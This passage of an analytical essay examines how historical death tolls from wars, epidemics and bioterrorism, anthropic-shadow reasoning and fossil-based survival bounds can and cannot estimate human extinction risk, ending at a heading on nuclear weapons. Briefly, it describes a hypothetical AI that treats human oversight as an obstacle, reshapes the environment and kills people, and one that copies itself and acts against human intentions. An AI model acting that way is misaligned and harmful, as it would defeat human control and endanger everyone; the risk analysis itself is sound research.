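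Clare also distrusted such a small number as a starting point. If the initial estimate is one extinction every 16 trillion years, raising it to 0.01% a year would require evidence more than a billion times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. He doubted that requiring such strong evidence was reasonable in a world with about 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. Grilo answered that people have poor intuitions about rare events and cannot feel the difference between 0.01% and 10^(−14). He added that he did not mean the figure as a preliminary best guess to update formally. Yet his post says that only "extraordinary evidence" could justify believing in a substantial risk of extinction from a nuclear, biological or AI war, which is true only if the tiny figure is the starting point.

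Greenblatt proposed testing the method on asteroids. Fitting curves to annual asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would give an astronomically small chance of an impact that killed a billion people. He argued that either huge upward revisions of such estimates are common or the method gives bad priors. Grilo replied that asteroids probably killed less than a ten-millionth of humanity in the deadliest year, so the extrapolation is far longer than for wars. He also cited a physical estimate by Jean-Marc Salotti (2022) that puts the annual risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at 2.2 × 10^(−14), which is also astronomically small.

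The first reply is good, but the second is about extinction, whereas the question was about a billion deaths. In any case, the physical estimate does not come from a death record. Two centuries of asteroid death records contain almost no information about large impacts, so a low estimate based on them would be right only by accident.

### The same method on six centuries of conflict

Grilo repeated the exercise in 2024 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using the Conflict Catalog, a dataset by Peter Brecke that covers 1400 to 2000. It includes civilian deaths and smaller conflicts but omits many early conflicts. When Grilo asked what share of deaths the dataset captures, Brecke suggested 3 to 5% in 1400, rising to 90% by 1900, and called this "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo scaled up each year's deaths accordingly.

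The adjustment moved the worst years from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. Grilo's formula multiplies recorded deaths in those years by about 12. This makes sense for the total if most conflicts are missing from the catalogue, but it may exaggerate the peaks, because historians have documented the Thirty Years' War much better than the missing conflicts. In the adjusted data, conflicts killed almost 1% of humanity in the worst year, more than three times the maximum in his earlier analysis.

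The two main curves also exchanged places:

| Curve fitted to the worst tenth of years | Annual extinction risk, 1816–2014 data | Annual extinction risk, 1400–2000 data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122% | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0 | 0.035% |
| Median across fits | 6.36 × 10^(−14) | 0 |

The high estimate came from the power law in 2023 and from the generalised Pareto in 2024. Grilo rejected the 2024 generalised Pareto result because the curve visibly missed the data, even though its R-squared was higher than the power law's (0.70 against 0.64). In doing so, Grilo in effect conceded Clauset's point about R-squared. The mean across fits, 0.59% a year, was no more credible, because at that rate humanity would have had about a 3% chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

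Grilo therefore fitted only power laws and varied how much of the tail he included. Fitting roughly the worst half of the years gave an annual extinction risk close to Clare's 0.0124%. Fitting only the years in which deaths exceeded about 0.1% of humanity gave roughly 0.001%, and fitting the worst 32 years gave a probability of 9 × 10^(−12). Moving the threshold changed the estimate by a factor of more than ten million, even though the dataset and type of curve stayed the same.

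He prefers the lowest figure because the worst years are the most relevant to extinction, and he considers 32 of them a sufficient sample. But the very worst years come from a single war, and their size depends on the rough correction for missing deaths. He also mentions the opposite possibility that the tail flattens beyond the data, making extreme events, which statisticians call "dragon kings", more common than a power law implies. A cause that usually kills few people but occasionally kills everyone would be an extreme case.

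### A toll that cannot exceed the population

A curve can respect the size of the population without ending early. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that killed more than 3,000 people each. They scaled every toll to today's population and then transformed it:

z = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L))

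Here y is the scaled toll, L is the smallest toll under study, H is the world population (7.2 billion when Cirillo and Taleb wrote) and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula barely changes tolls far below H, so 72 million deaths become about 72.4 million. It increases tolls closer to H by much more. Half of humanity, 3.6 billion, becomes about 5 billion, all but one person becomes about 163 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. Because the transformed toll has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit a curve that has no upper limit either, then convert the results back to real deaths.

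Their generalised Pareto fit had a shape parameter of +1.59, equivalent to a tail exponent of about 0.63, whereas the shape parameter in Grilo's best fit in 2023 was negative. They used the curve to estimate the average toll, which would be infinite with a tail this heavy if the population were unlimited. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths in today's terms, they estimated an average of 37 million, about twice the recorded average. They concluded that the recorded average understates how destructive wars are, because the rare events that would raise it most have not happened yet.

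Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values imply that about 7 in 10,000 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least 99% of humanity, though they did not estimate the chance of extinction themselves. This weakens Grilo's argument that a finite population makes extinction astronomically unlikely. But Cirillo and Taleb's formula assumes that the finite population has little effect on the distribution of death tolls until a war has killed a large part of humanity. If wars tend to run out of soldiers, supplies or reachable victims long before then, the probability of larger death tolls falls much faster than the formula implies.

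Their data also include some very large ancient events, the deadliest of which, relative to population, was the Three Kingdoms wars in China. These killed an estimated 19% of humanity over several decades. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that historians often combine separate conflicts under one name, and that many old tolls are unreliable. To test whether these problems affected their result, they removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, many thousands of times. The shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials. The heavy tail is therefore robust within the range of the data, but resampling past wars cannot show whether it continues beyond the largest of them.

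*Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020) applied the same method to epidemics of the past 2,500 years and again found a very heavy tail. Estimating extinction risk requires less extrapolation for epidemics than for wars, since the Black Death may have killed 10% of humanity or more, but a heavy tail still does not show whether a disease could reach and kill the survivors.

### Biological attacks

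The record is much thinner for deliberate attacks with pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a power law for casualties from biological and chemical terrorism with a tail exponent of about 0.5. Starting from a single death, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is

(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^(−6), or about 1 in 700,000.

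The 10% is a judgement with no data behind it, and the final estimate is proportional to it. Grilo criticised this kind of step because people tend to choose probabilities between 1% and 99% for events they do not understand, even when the right number might be far smaller. Still, the assumption separates the death toll, which the curve is meant to predict, from whether the survivors would recover. Clare reads extinction directly from the curve, which leaves any assumption about recovery unstated.

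The assumed frequency is probably too high. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but most of the recorded incidents killed nobody. In the report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents caused deaths (the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people), and 24 biocrimes caused one death in total. Assuming one lethal attack about every 20 years would lower the estimate to about 7 × 10^(−8). The curve must then extend from a handful of deaths to five billion. It also includes chemical weapons, although they cannot spread from person to person and only a contagious agent could plausibly kill billions.

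For biological warfare, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a tail exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assumed that 10% of wars that killed more than five billion people would do so with biological weapons, and that 10% of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10^(−7) a year. They also made two estimates without a casualty tail. For one, they multiplied the estimated risk of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens by an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe, which gave between 1.6 × 10^(−8) and 8 × 10^(−7) a year. The other came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%, or about 0.02% a year. They present all of these as rough guesses, and they expect advances in biotechnology to matter more than anything in the historical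 data.

Humanity survived the 601 years from 1400 to 2000, which by the rule of three puts the annual probability of extinction below about 0.5%, assuming that it stayed constant. That rules out the most pessimistic of Grilo's fits, but not Clare's estimate or zero. Below that limit, the result depends on the type of curve, the threshold and the weight given to each model, and the recorded death tolls are too few and too far from extinction to settle any of these choices. A forecaster who used the tail of the distribution of war deaths as a prior for AI would face the same uncertainty, even if AI killed people in exactly the way that wars do.

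## Why extinction is missing from the record

In the war estimates, extinction is one more point on the severity axis, with ten times as many deaths as a war that kills 10% of humanity. But it differs from smaller death tolls in two ways. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the curve has to change somewhere, possibly just short of 100%. And no one would be left to look back on an extinction, so some researchers argue that a long history without one is weak evidence that the risk is low.

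### The edge of the severity scale

Human extinction is permanent and would end the historical record, so no catalogue of death tolls will ever contain a case of it. An estimate that extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year therefore cannot be checked against past cases. Historians can count how often smaller losses occur, because a population that loses a third of its members can recover and suffer the same loss again.

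Measuring catastrophes by the fraction of people killed makes the gap between a large catastrophe and extinction look small. A 100% death toll is only ten times a 10% one, but an event that killed 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people, and one that killed 99.99% would leave about 800,000. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments where people live and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children.

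Estimating the chance of extinction from a power law involves an unstated decision about how to treat impossibly large tolls. Of the probability that Braumoeller's curve gives to tolls of at least 8 billion, about 70% belongs to tolls above 16 billion, which no war can reach. Clare counted the whole probability as extinction, which treats the impossible tolls as deaths of exactly 100% of the population. He could have spread them over tolls between 10% and 99% of the population, or discarded them, and the fit to past wars would have been just as good. Cirillo and Taleb illustrate the problem with two curves, a "real" tail that is limited by the size of the population and an "apparent" tail that is not. The two are practically indistinguishable over the observed range and separate only near the limit.

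### Two shapes near 100%

On a graph with the death fraction along the bottom and the chance of exceeding it up the side, both on logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line sloping down to the right. If the probability thins out, the line bends downwards before the right-hand edge and falls to almost nothing. If the probability collects at 100%, the line levels off and then drops vertically at the edge. If 20 out of 100 large events kill at least half of humanity, perhaps none of those 20 kills everyone in the first case, while 19 of them might in the second.

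Wars and epidemics tend to weaken as they kill the people they depend on. Armies run short of soldiers and supplies, and a pathogen runs short of hosts as people die or become immune. People on islands or in remote valleys may never meet a carrier. *Extinction of the human species* reports no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008. Nuclear war could kill far more people than any past war, mainly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave some 3 billion alive. Another group expects less smoke and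 milder effects.

Asteroids are the standard example of the opposite shape, because every impact above a certain size would kill everyone. Researchers disagree about what that size is. Many think that an impact like the one 66 million years ago, by an asteroid about ten kilometres across, could cause human extinction, but Salotti, whose estimate of the asteroid risk Grilo used, thinks that some people would survive it. The usual limit might also not apply to a pathogen that did not depend on human hosts. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. They feared that such bacteria would evade predators and the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Bacteria that could spread through other species and the environment would not die out when people did.

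The chance of extinction depends partly on whether killing people weakens the cause of the deaths, and partly on whether the survivors' fates are independent. Suppose that 100 isolated groups remain after a disaster, and each has a 10% chance of surviving. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them die is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all depend on one thing, such as whether crops will grow again before stored food runs out, that probability is 90%. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, so even a good estimate of the average toll would not reveal the chance of extinction. Duration also matters, because anyone with a month's supplies can wait out a hazard that lasts a month. So does whether the survivors are pursued, because distance would then no longer protect them.

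AI could cause a catastrophe that slows down as people die, or one that does not. If people used AI to build stronger weapons or new pathogens, the limits on deaths from war and disease would still partly apply. Those limits might not apply if people lost control of an AI system. *Extinction of the human species* describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, killing people as a side effect. If anyone built such a system, its changes to the environment would not slow down as the population fell.

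### What survivors can infer from survival

Only outcomes that leave survivors can enter the record, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this bias makes people underestimate the hazards that could have killed them. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of a huge eruption within a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

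Picture 1,000 planets in this position. The eruption happens on 500 of them and kills everyone on 450. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past. The eruption therefore appears in the history of 1 in 11 surviving populations, or about 9%, although the true chance was 50%. In symbols, with P for the chance of the catastrophe and Q for the chance of surviving it, the survivors' figure is

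PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

and it is too low by a factor of (1 − P + PQ) / Q, which is 5.5 here. If only 1% survived an eruption, the factor would be 50.5. As Q approaches zero it grows without limit, from which Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history deserves "no confidence" as a source of probabilities for events certain to kill everyone.

The "anthropic shadow" is the region of the record where events that were both very large and recent would be hidden from us. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. The database of known craters has a gap where large, young ones would be, but very large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none anyway.

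The problem is greatest for hazards estimated mainly from the Earth's own past, and smaller where there is independent evidence, such as astronomers' counts of asteroids now in orbit. Craters on the Moon could also help, since erosion there is far slower, but scientists cannot yet date enough of them precisely.

### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the factor of 5.5 is the answer to the wrong question. It describes how often survivors will find an eruption in their past if the chance is already known to be 50%. A forecaster instead knows what happened and has to estimate the chance. Survival is then itself evidence against a high risk, because populations that face one rarely last.

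Suppose that humanity has lived through 11 periods, with one eruption in total, and that it has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. The table compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period. In one, the chance equals the observed frequency, and in the other it is 5.5 times as high.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Which hypothesis it favours |
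|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| The survivors find exactly one past eruption | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

When both rows are taken into account, the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate of the true rate, as it would be for a coin. The argument for a shadow uses only the second row. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods does suggest a true rate above the observed one. Thomas compares ignoring the first row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

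Ćirković and colleagues' own general model supports him. They consider N possible disasters, each of which occurs with probability α and kills everyone with probability β. The probability that an observer exists and sees k past disasters is proportional to

α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The lethality β appears only in the last factor, so it cannot change which value of α fits the record best. That value is k/N, the observed frequency.

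Crisford reached the same conclusion earlier in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He compared survival to the colour of the sky in a world where that colour is correlated with the risk. An observer who fully accounts for the colour reaches the same estimate of the risk as one who ignores it. He said he was extremely uncertain, partly because so many capable people accepted the anthropic shadow.

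### Assumptions about who is observing

A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that survival is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas answers with an example about people who live to 100. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their not having died of heart attacks is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence. In both cases the researcher ends up observing ten living centenarians, none of whom could have reported their own death. The evidence differs because only the first method guaranteed a sample of survivors.

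The correction for the shadow is therefore right if somebody was bound to be in humanity's position whatever the risk, and if each of us was bound to be such a person. The first condition holds in a universe with enough planets, because a few populations will be lucky however dangerous their planets are. If people should also reason as though they were certain to be among the lucky ones, only the second row of the table remains.

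Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on a Mars free of volcanoes and studies the Earth's history. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so she can use the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence of a low eruption rate. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Whatever the eruption rate, each of them could have turned out to be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why learning which one should favour a higher rate. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

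The argument assumes, as Thomas states openly, that someone who knows who they are and is told that a coin has a chance p of landing heads should assign probability p to heads. A rival approach applies this rule to a person who knows only that they exist. Suppose this person thinks the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100. Learning that they are a particular individual, say Jacob, favours the smaller world by ten to one, because each person makes up a larger share of it. Dangerous worlds tend to contain fewer people over their whole history, so this reasoning, which philosophers call the doomsday argument, raises the estimated risk.

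Some cancel the effect with the "self-indication assumption", which treats a person's existence as evidence for worlds with many people. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule for people who know who they are, and to accept whatever it implies for someone who doesn't. He expects others to dispute this. But the doomsday argument's pessimism comes from how few people will ever live, whereas the shadow is supposed to come from missing events in the past, so accepting one does not establish the other.

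### Near-misses

Grilo had a simpler reason for thinking that selection hardly affected his war estimates. A war that killed everyone would have left nobody to study it, but a war that killed 20% or 50% of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, and his data contain no such war.

This argument works if extinction is the far end of a smooth curve. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1, there are nine events that kill between 10% and almost all of humanity for every extinction, and selection effects do not remove those events from the record. But their absence is only weak evidence over a period as short as Grilo's, which runs from 1816 to 2014. By his own calculation, an extinction risk as high as Clare's implies at most about a 0.08% chance per year of a war that kills 10% of humanity, so the chance of seeing no such war in those 199 years was at least 85%.

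The argument fails if a type of catastrophe would most likely kill everyone, because it would then produce few near-misses. A planet could go a very long time without a moderately deadly asteroid and still be hit by one that kills everyone. The only evidence about the risk would be that people had survived so far. Selection may also hide some near-misses, since Ćirković and colleagues point out that a catastrophe can prevent observers from existing for some time afterwards. If a disaster had killed 99.99% of humanity in 1800, there might be no one studying death tolls now, although there could be again in a few thousand years.

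### The limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes, including ones nobody has thought of. Their method resembles the rule of three. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and asked how high μ could be before humanity's age became implausible. The oldest fossils securely identified as modern human are about 200,000 years old. A species has a 10% chance of lasting that long at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000.

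| Start of the record | Years of survival | Annual rate that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | Annual rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

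The last row gives the lowest limit but requires the most generous assumptions. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several human species have died out. Using this limit also means assuming that much earlier humans faced hazards at least as great as ours.

Early humans could not measure their own track record, so perhaps only lineages that had already lasted a long time could ever make this calculation. To account for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species takes to reach "observerhood", the stage at which it can collect and analyse such data. In one version, observerhood arrives by chance, with the same probability every year. However small that probability, the limits in the table rise by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few lineages that reached observerhood would have done so unusually fast and would have short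 histories. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and observerhood after a million, the average successful lineage would reach observerhood in about 1,000 years. A history of 200,000 years therefore still points to a low risk.

The result changes only if it is practically impossible for observers to appear early. If they always take, say, 195,000 years to appear, every observer will belong to a species that has survived at least that long, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The timetable was not fixed if some communities could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others.

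Thomas thinks that even a fixed timetable would make no difference. The adjusted models assume that humanity survived long enough to become an observer, and count only the remaining years as evidence. But humanity also had to survive the earlier years, so those are evidence too. When he includes all the years in the formula, the limits return to their original values. The two papers therefore differ much more in their theory than in their answers.

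Other evidence supports a low figure without relying on human survival. Fossils suggest that a mammal species has at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. The median early human species lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. There have been 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Of the hazards that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked, only large volcanic eruptions might occur more often than once in 14,000 years. One estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, close to that limit, but it counts many eruptions that would not threaten the species. Archaeological sites in South Africa show people thriving before and after the Toba eruption, the largest of the last two million years.

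### A line that predicts extinction every 5,000 years

This limit can test a casualty tail at extinction, the one point for which there are no recorded death tolls. On Steinhardt's line, events that kill at least 10% of humanity occur 0.002 times a year. Extinction would kill ten times that fraction and occur a tenth as often, 0.0002 times a year, or once every 5,000 years.

Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. The line predicts an average of 60 extinction-level events over that time, which implies a survival probability of e^(−60), about 1 in 10^26. This prediction is too far off to be explained by the choice of fossil or by a selection effect that doubles the limit. For the line to agree with even the 1 in 87,000 limit, an event that kills more than 10% of people could have at most a 1 in 174 chance of killing everyone, instead of 1 in 10.

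Humanity's survival refutes the combined claim that 10% events have always been this common and that the line continues straight to 100%. The second part may be false because the largest wars and epidemics are rarer than the line predicts, as their mechanisms suggest. The first part is also doubtful, because for most of those 300,000 years people lived in small, scattered groups that could not have sustained a world war or passed a plague from China to Europe. If the line applied only to the last 10,000 years, it would predict two extinctions, and humanity would have had a 14% chance of surviving. If it applied only since 1500, the period that supplied Steinhardt's rates, the chance would be 90%. Survival through deep prehistory therefore rules out the line as a permanent law, but is weaker evidence about an interconnected world.

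Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limit only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined, which can exclude even natural hazards. Seth Baum, a risk researcher cited in *Extinction of the human species*, objects that the limit does not account for how natural threats interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. For example, an eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might now disrupt the trade that feeds cities. The limit still has some use in such cases, because someone who believes that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions raised the risk by a factor of at least 14, or as much as 870 if the record of the whole genus is the right comparison.

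New technologies, including AI, have no such baseline. For nuclear weapons, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only an annual extinction risk above about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how such a risk could easily exceed the natural one. President Kennedy put the odds of the crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars ended in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, but 200,000 years of human survival cannot show that they are too high.

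The distant past can put an upper limit on estimates of the risk from a new machine only if the same process has already occurred in nature. Physicists used this argument when people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies for billions of years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues object that the Earth's survival is a selected observation, while on Thomas's reasoning it is sound evidence. Either way, the argument needs a natural process that closely resembles the machine, and no such process exists for an AI system that can plan, copy itself and act against human intentions.

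## How new weapons changed the death tolls of war

New weapons are the closest thing in the historical record to a test of whether a technology can change the likelihood of extremely deadly wars. If machine guns or bombers made such wars more likely, there should be more of them among the wars fought after those weapons appeared. The data do show such a change, but in the best-known study it comes around 1789, long before either weapon existed.

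### The break around 1789

*Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) gives the battle deaths on all sides for 118 non-colonial wars between 1495 and 1997 in which at least one major power fought. Above 10,000 battle deaths, the tolls follow a power law, with a tail exponent of 0.65 for wars that began before the French Revolution of 1789 and 0.35 for later ones. With these exponents, the chance that a war that kills 10,000 will reach 10 million rises from about 1 in 90 before the Revolution to about 1 in 11 after it. Cederman and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 220 times.

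The analysis dated the change in war death tolls by comparing, for each year, the wars of the 75 years before it with those of the 75 years after. The difference passed the usual 95% threshold only when the dividing year fell between 1780 and 1790. The change still appeared when each toll was measured as a share of the world population at the time.

They propose a political explanation. Kings had fought with mercenaries and professional soldiers, who were expensive and limited in number. Revolutionary France called up its citizens, many of whom now regarded the state as their own, and its rivals had to do the same or lose. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, wrote that war had again become "the business of the people".

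Cederman and colleagues turn this into a model of two states that arm against each other. The number of soldiers in the first state, S₁, grows at the rate

dS₁/dt = g (S₁/N₁)^b (S₂/N₂)^c

Here N₁ and N₂ are the two populations and g is a constant. The exponent b describes how much a state's existing mobilisation encourages it to mobilise further, and c describes the effect of the enemy's mobilisation. If war can break out at any point in the build-up, and deaths are proportional to the number of soldiers, the death tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of b + c − 1. The observed change then means that b + c fell from 1.65 to 1.35. A lower sum makes mobilisation faster, because the exponents apply to fractions below one. When each state has mobilised 1% of its people, the next soldiers join four times as fast as they would have with the earlier sum.

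The model shows that mobilisation could have caused the break, but the exponents alone cannot show that it did. In a second version of the model, war becomes more likely as the build-up accelerates, which also lowers the tail exponent. A change in when wars broke out could therefore have produced the same fall from 0.65 to 0.35 without any change in how quickly states mobilised. Other evidence supports the mobilisation account. The distribution of military personnel across countries followed a power law at the peaks of the two world wars, in 1917 and 1945, but not in 1910 or 1938. Even so, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which Cederman co-authored, says that researchers still lack a clear understanding of how some wars become so large.

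### Separating weapons from everything else

To test weapons as a rival explanation for the break, Cederman and colleagues divided each toll by world economic output per person, a rough measure of technology, and found that the break remained. They also point out that historians date the effect of industry on warfare to the late nineteenth century, and that wars since 1816 have had similar tail exponents in Europe, Asia and the Middle East despite large economic differences.

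The argument from timing is the strongest of these. Output per person is a poor measure of how deadly weapons are, since it grew perhaps tenfold over the five centuries while the killing power of artillery grew thousands of times. Comparing exponents can also miss a real effect. If a new weapon doubled the deaths in every war, the exponent would stay the same, but with an exponent of 0.35, the chance of exceeding any given large toll would rise by 27%.

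Their list of wars can be divided more finely. The table below applies their formula for the exponent to four periods instead of two.

| Wars that began in | Wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths | Tail exponent | Relative chance of a tenfold toll | Deadliest war (battle deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 24 | 0.88 | 13% | Ottoman War of 1537 (97,000) |
| 1600–1788 | 29 | 0.53 | 29% | Thirty Years' War (2.1 million) |
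| 1789–1913 | 11 | 0.44 | 36% | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars (2.5 million) |
| 1914–1997 | 8 | 0.27 | 54% | Second World War (26.5 million) |

The exponent falls from each period to the next, with the smallest drop at 1789. The periods are arbitrary and the last two contain few wars, so the drop after 1913 could easily be chance. But the figures are compatible with a tail that thickened gradually as states, armies and arsenals grew, and weapons could explain more of that gradual change than of a single break in the 1780s. The results also depend on how the list groups campaigns. It counts the five wars of the emperor Charles V separately, but most of the fighting from 1792 to 1815 as one war.

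The tail can thicken without the typical war becoming worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) reports that European wars were more common and, on average, bloodier before the French Revolution. Cederman and colleagues' list helps to reconcile this with the thicker tail. Before 1789, 53 of the 79 wars reached 10,000 battle deaths, but only 19 of the 39 later wars did. A larger share of the later wars stayed small, but the rest were much more likely to become enormous. Extended to eight billion deaths, the curves for the two periods differ about sixtyfold, which adds to the uncertainty in war-based estimates of extinction.

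### Deadlier weapons and scattered armies

Weapons could improve greatly without a matching rise in deaths because soldiers changed how they fought. The military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure both sides of this. In a chapter of the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army, he gave each weapon an index of how many people it could put out of action in an hour under ideal conditions:

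index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × share of hits that disable × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is one plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards. Dupuy assumed that a seventeenth-century musket would fire 40 shots an hour, that 60% of the shots would hit, and that 80% of the hits would disable. After adjusting for range and misfires, he got an index of 19, slightly below the sword's.

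| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Seventeenth-century musket | 19 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-nineteenth-century rifle | 154 |
| Eighteenth-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| First World War machine gun | about 12,700 |
| French 75 mm gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2.2 million |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48.6 million |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661.5 million |

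For weapons that strike an area, Dupuy assumed that targets stood in a packed crowd, with four square feet per person. The last figure is the number of people who would fit in a circle with a radius of 5.5 miles at that density. No army has ever stood that close together within range of modern weapons, so the index measures what a weapon could do to people who took no precautions.

Dupuy compared the index with results from eight Napoleonic battles and eight from the American Civil War. The Civil War rifle's index is more than three times the flintlock musket's, but each rifle caused only 1.84 times as many casualties. Cannon became less effective because the rifle's longer range kept armies further apart. A Napoleonic cannon caused 3.4 times as many casualties as a Civil War one. Overall, the average army lost almost the same percentage of its soldiers in both sets of battles. Dupuy called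 these results tentative, and he had to estimate which weapons had caused which wounds.

Armies later spread out much further. In the combat model that Dupuy built from this work, an army in the Napoleonic Wars occupies about 20 times as much ground as an ancient army of the same size. This rises to about 250 times as much in the First World War and about 3,000 times as much in the Second World War.

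Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, checked this account against a database of 605 engagements. The percentage of soldiers lost per day stayed roughly level from the 1600s until the Napoleonic Wars, then fell steadily through to the Arab-Israeli wars, which supports Dupuy's general claim that armies adapted. But daily losses fell between the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War even though the number of soldiers per kilometre of front hardly changed, and Lawrence found no correlation between dispersion and casualties. He suspects that longer-range fighting and better use of cover also protected soldiers, and that a more careful analysis might find the connection.

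Wars did not become less deadly overall when daily loss rates fell. A war's battle deaths roughly equal the number of soldiers in combat multiplied by the days they fight and each soldier's daily chance of being killed. Soldiers lowered their daily risk by spreading out and digging in, but conscription put more of them in combat and continuous fronts kept them fighting for more days. Nearly nine million soldiers died in the First World War, even though an average day of battle killed or wounded a smaller share of an army than in Napoleon's time. Technology affected all three factors, since railways and factories kept the mass armies in the field, so it is hard to separate the deaths caused by weapons from those caused by mobilisation.

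### Soldiers who survive their wounds

Medicine also lowers death tolls without making war less violent. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that battle deaths have fallen partly because military medicine has improved, so the fall overstates the decline of war. For much of modern history, armies had about three wounded soldiers for each one killed. For US forces in recent wars, the ratio has been closer to ten to one, thanks to body armour, rapid evacuation and better surgery.

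If 100,000 soldiers are hit, 25,000 die at the old ratio and about 9,000 at the new one, so recorded deaths fall by almost two-thirds with the same number of casualties. Some wars would fall below the 1,000 battle deaths that many databases require for inclusion. Survival has improved less in poorer armies, which lack helicopters and field hospitals. The improvement would probably also shrink in a very large war, because the wounded would overwhelm the hospitals, so it may do little to limit the death tolls of the largest wars.

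### Nuclear weapons since 1945

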